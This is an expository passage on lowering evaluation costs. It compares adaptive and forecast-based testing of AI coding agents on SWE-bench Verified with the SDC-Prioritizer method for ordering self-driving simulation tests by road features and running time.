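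Forecasts for a new pairing of a known model with a known scaffold scored 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified, close to the 0.949 possible with complete results. Ge and colleagues started an adaptive test of 30 such agents from these forecasts. Before the first task, the ability estimate was already as accurate as one from about 10 random tasks, but the advantage was gone after about 40 tasks. They put the cost of a full 500-task run at $350 to $500, so the forecasts save only $7 to $10 per agent. The saving would be far larger on a benchmark where each task costs $30.

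### Ranking roads for driving simulators

Developers of self-driving cars face similar costs when they rerun simulated drives after a software change. *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2021) introduced SDC-Prioritizer, which orders these tests before running any of them. Each test is a virtual road, and the car fails if it strays more than two metres from the centre of its lane.

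The method describes each road by 16 features, including its length, the number of left and right turns, and the angle and radius of its bends. It puts the features on a common scale and measures how different two roads are by the distance between their feature lists. One version searches for the order with the highest value of

$$f = \sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{\text{distance}(t_i,\,t_{i-1})}{\text{cost}(t_i)\times i}$$

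where $t_i$ is the road in position $i$ and its cost is the simulation time in earlier runs. This is a form of information per unit of cost, with variety as a guess at information. If one road is 4 units from the previous road and takes 100 seconds, and another is 3 units away and takes 50 seconds, the second adds more for its cost. The formula compares each road only with the one before it, so an order that alternates between two kinds of road could score well.

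A second version treats variety and running time as separate goals and picks a compromise between them. It cut the time needed to find failures by an average of 25.5% compared with random orders, but by only 3% compared with a simpler method that picks one road at a time. In the first 20% of the running time, it found about 63 more failures than the simpler method. Computing the order added at most 0.45% to the test running time.

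*The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (2026) considers how the car moves as well as the shape of the road, and *SimFusion* (2026) combines simulations with different levels of detail. If the car tends to fail on the same roads in both, a coarse simulation could screen roads for a detailed one, much as a small language model can screen questions for a large one.

The running time of a simulated drive is much easier to predict than the cost of an agent task. Birchler and colleagues note that simulation time grows with the length of the road, so times from earlier runs are a good guide. An agent might solve a task in ten steps or keep trying until it reaches its token limit, and changing the model or scaffold changes the cost. Successive halving lost some of its advantage when Srinivasan and Menzies hid the cost of each run until it had finished.

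Physics also links the shape of a road to the risk of failure. On a flat bend of radius $r$, the highest safe speed is $\sqrt{\mu r g}$, where $\mu$ is the grip of the tyres and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. With a grip of 0.8, this speed is about 32 km/h for a radius of 10 metres and 64 km/h for 40 metres. A tester can therefore recognise a dangerous bend without earlier test results.

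No such formula exists for agent tasks, and simple features are unreliable predictors of failure. In Asgari and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Verified, choosing the tasks with the longest descriptions found 34 failures per 100 tasks, compared with 27 for random choice. On Terminal-Bench, the same method found slightly fewer failures than random choice. Roads may look more predictable partly because these driving tests checked only whether the car stayed in its lane. With traffic, the result would also depend on other vehicles, which the 16 road features do not describe.
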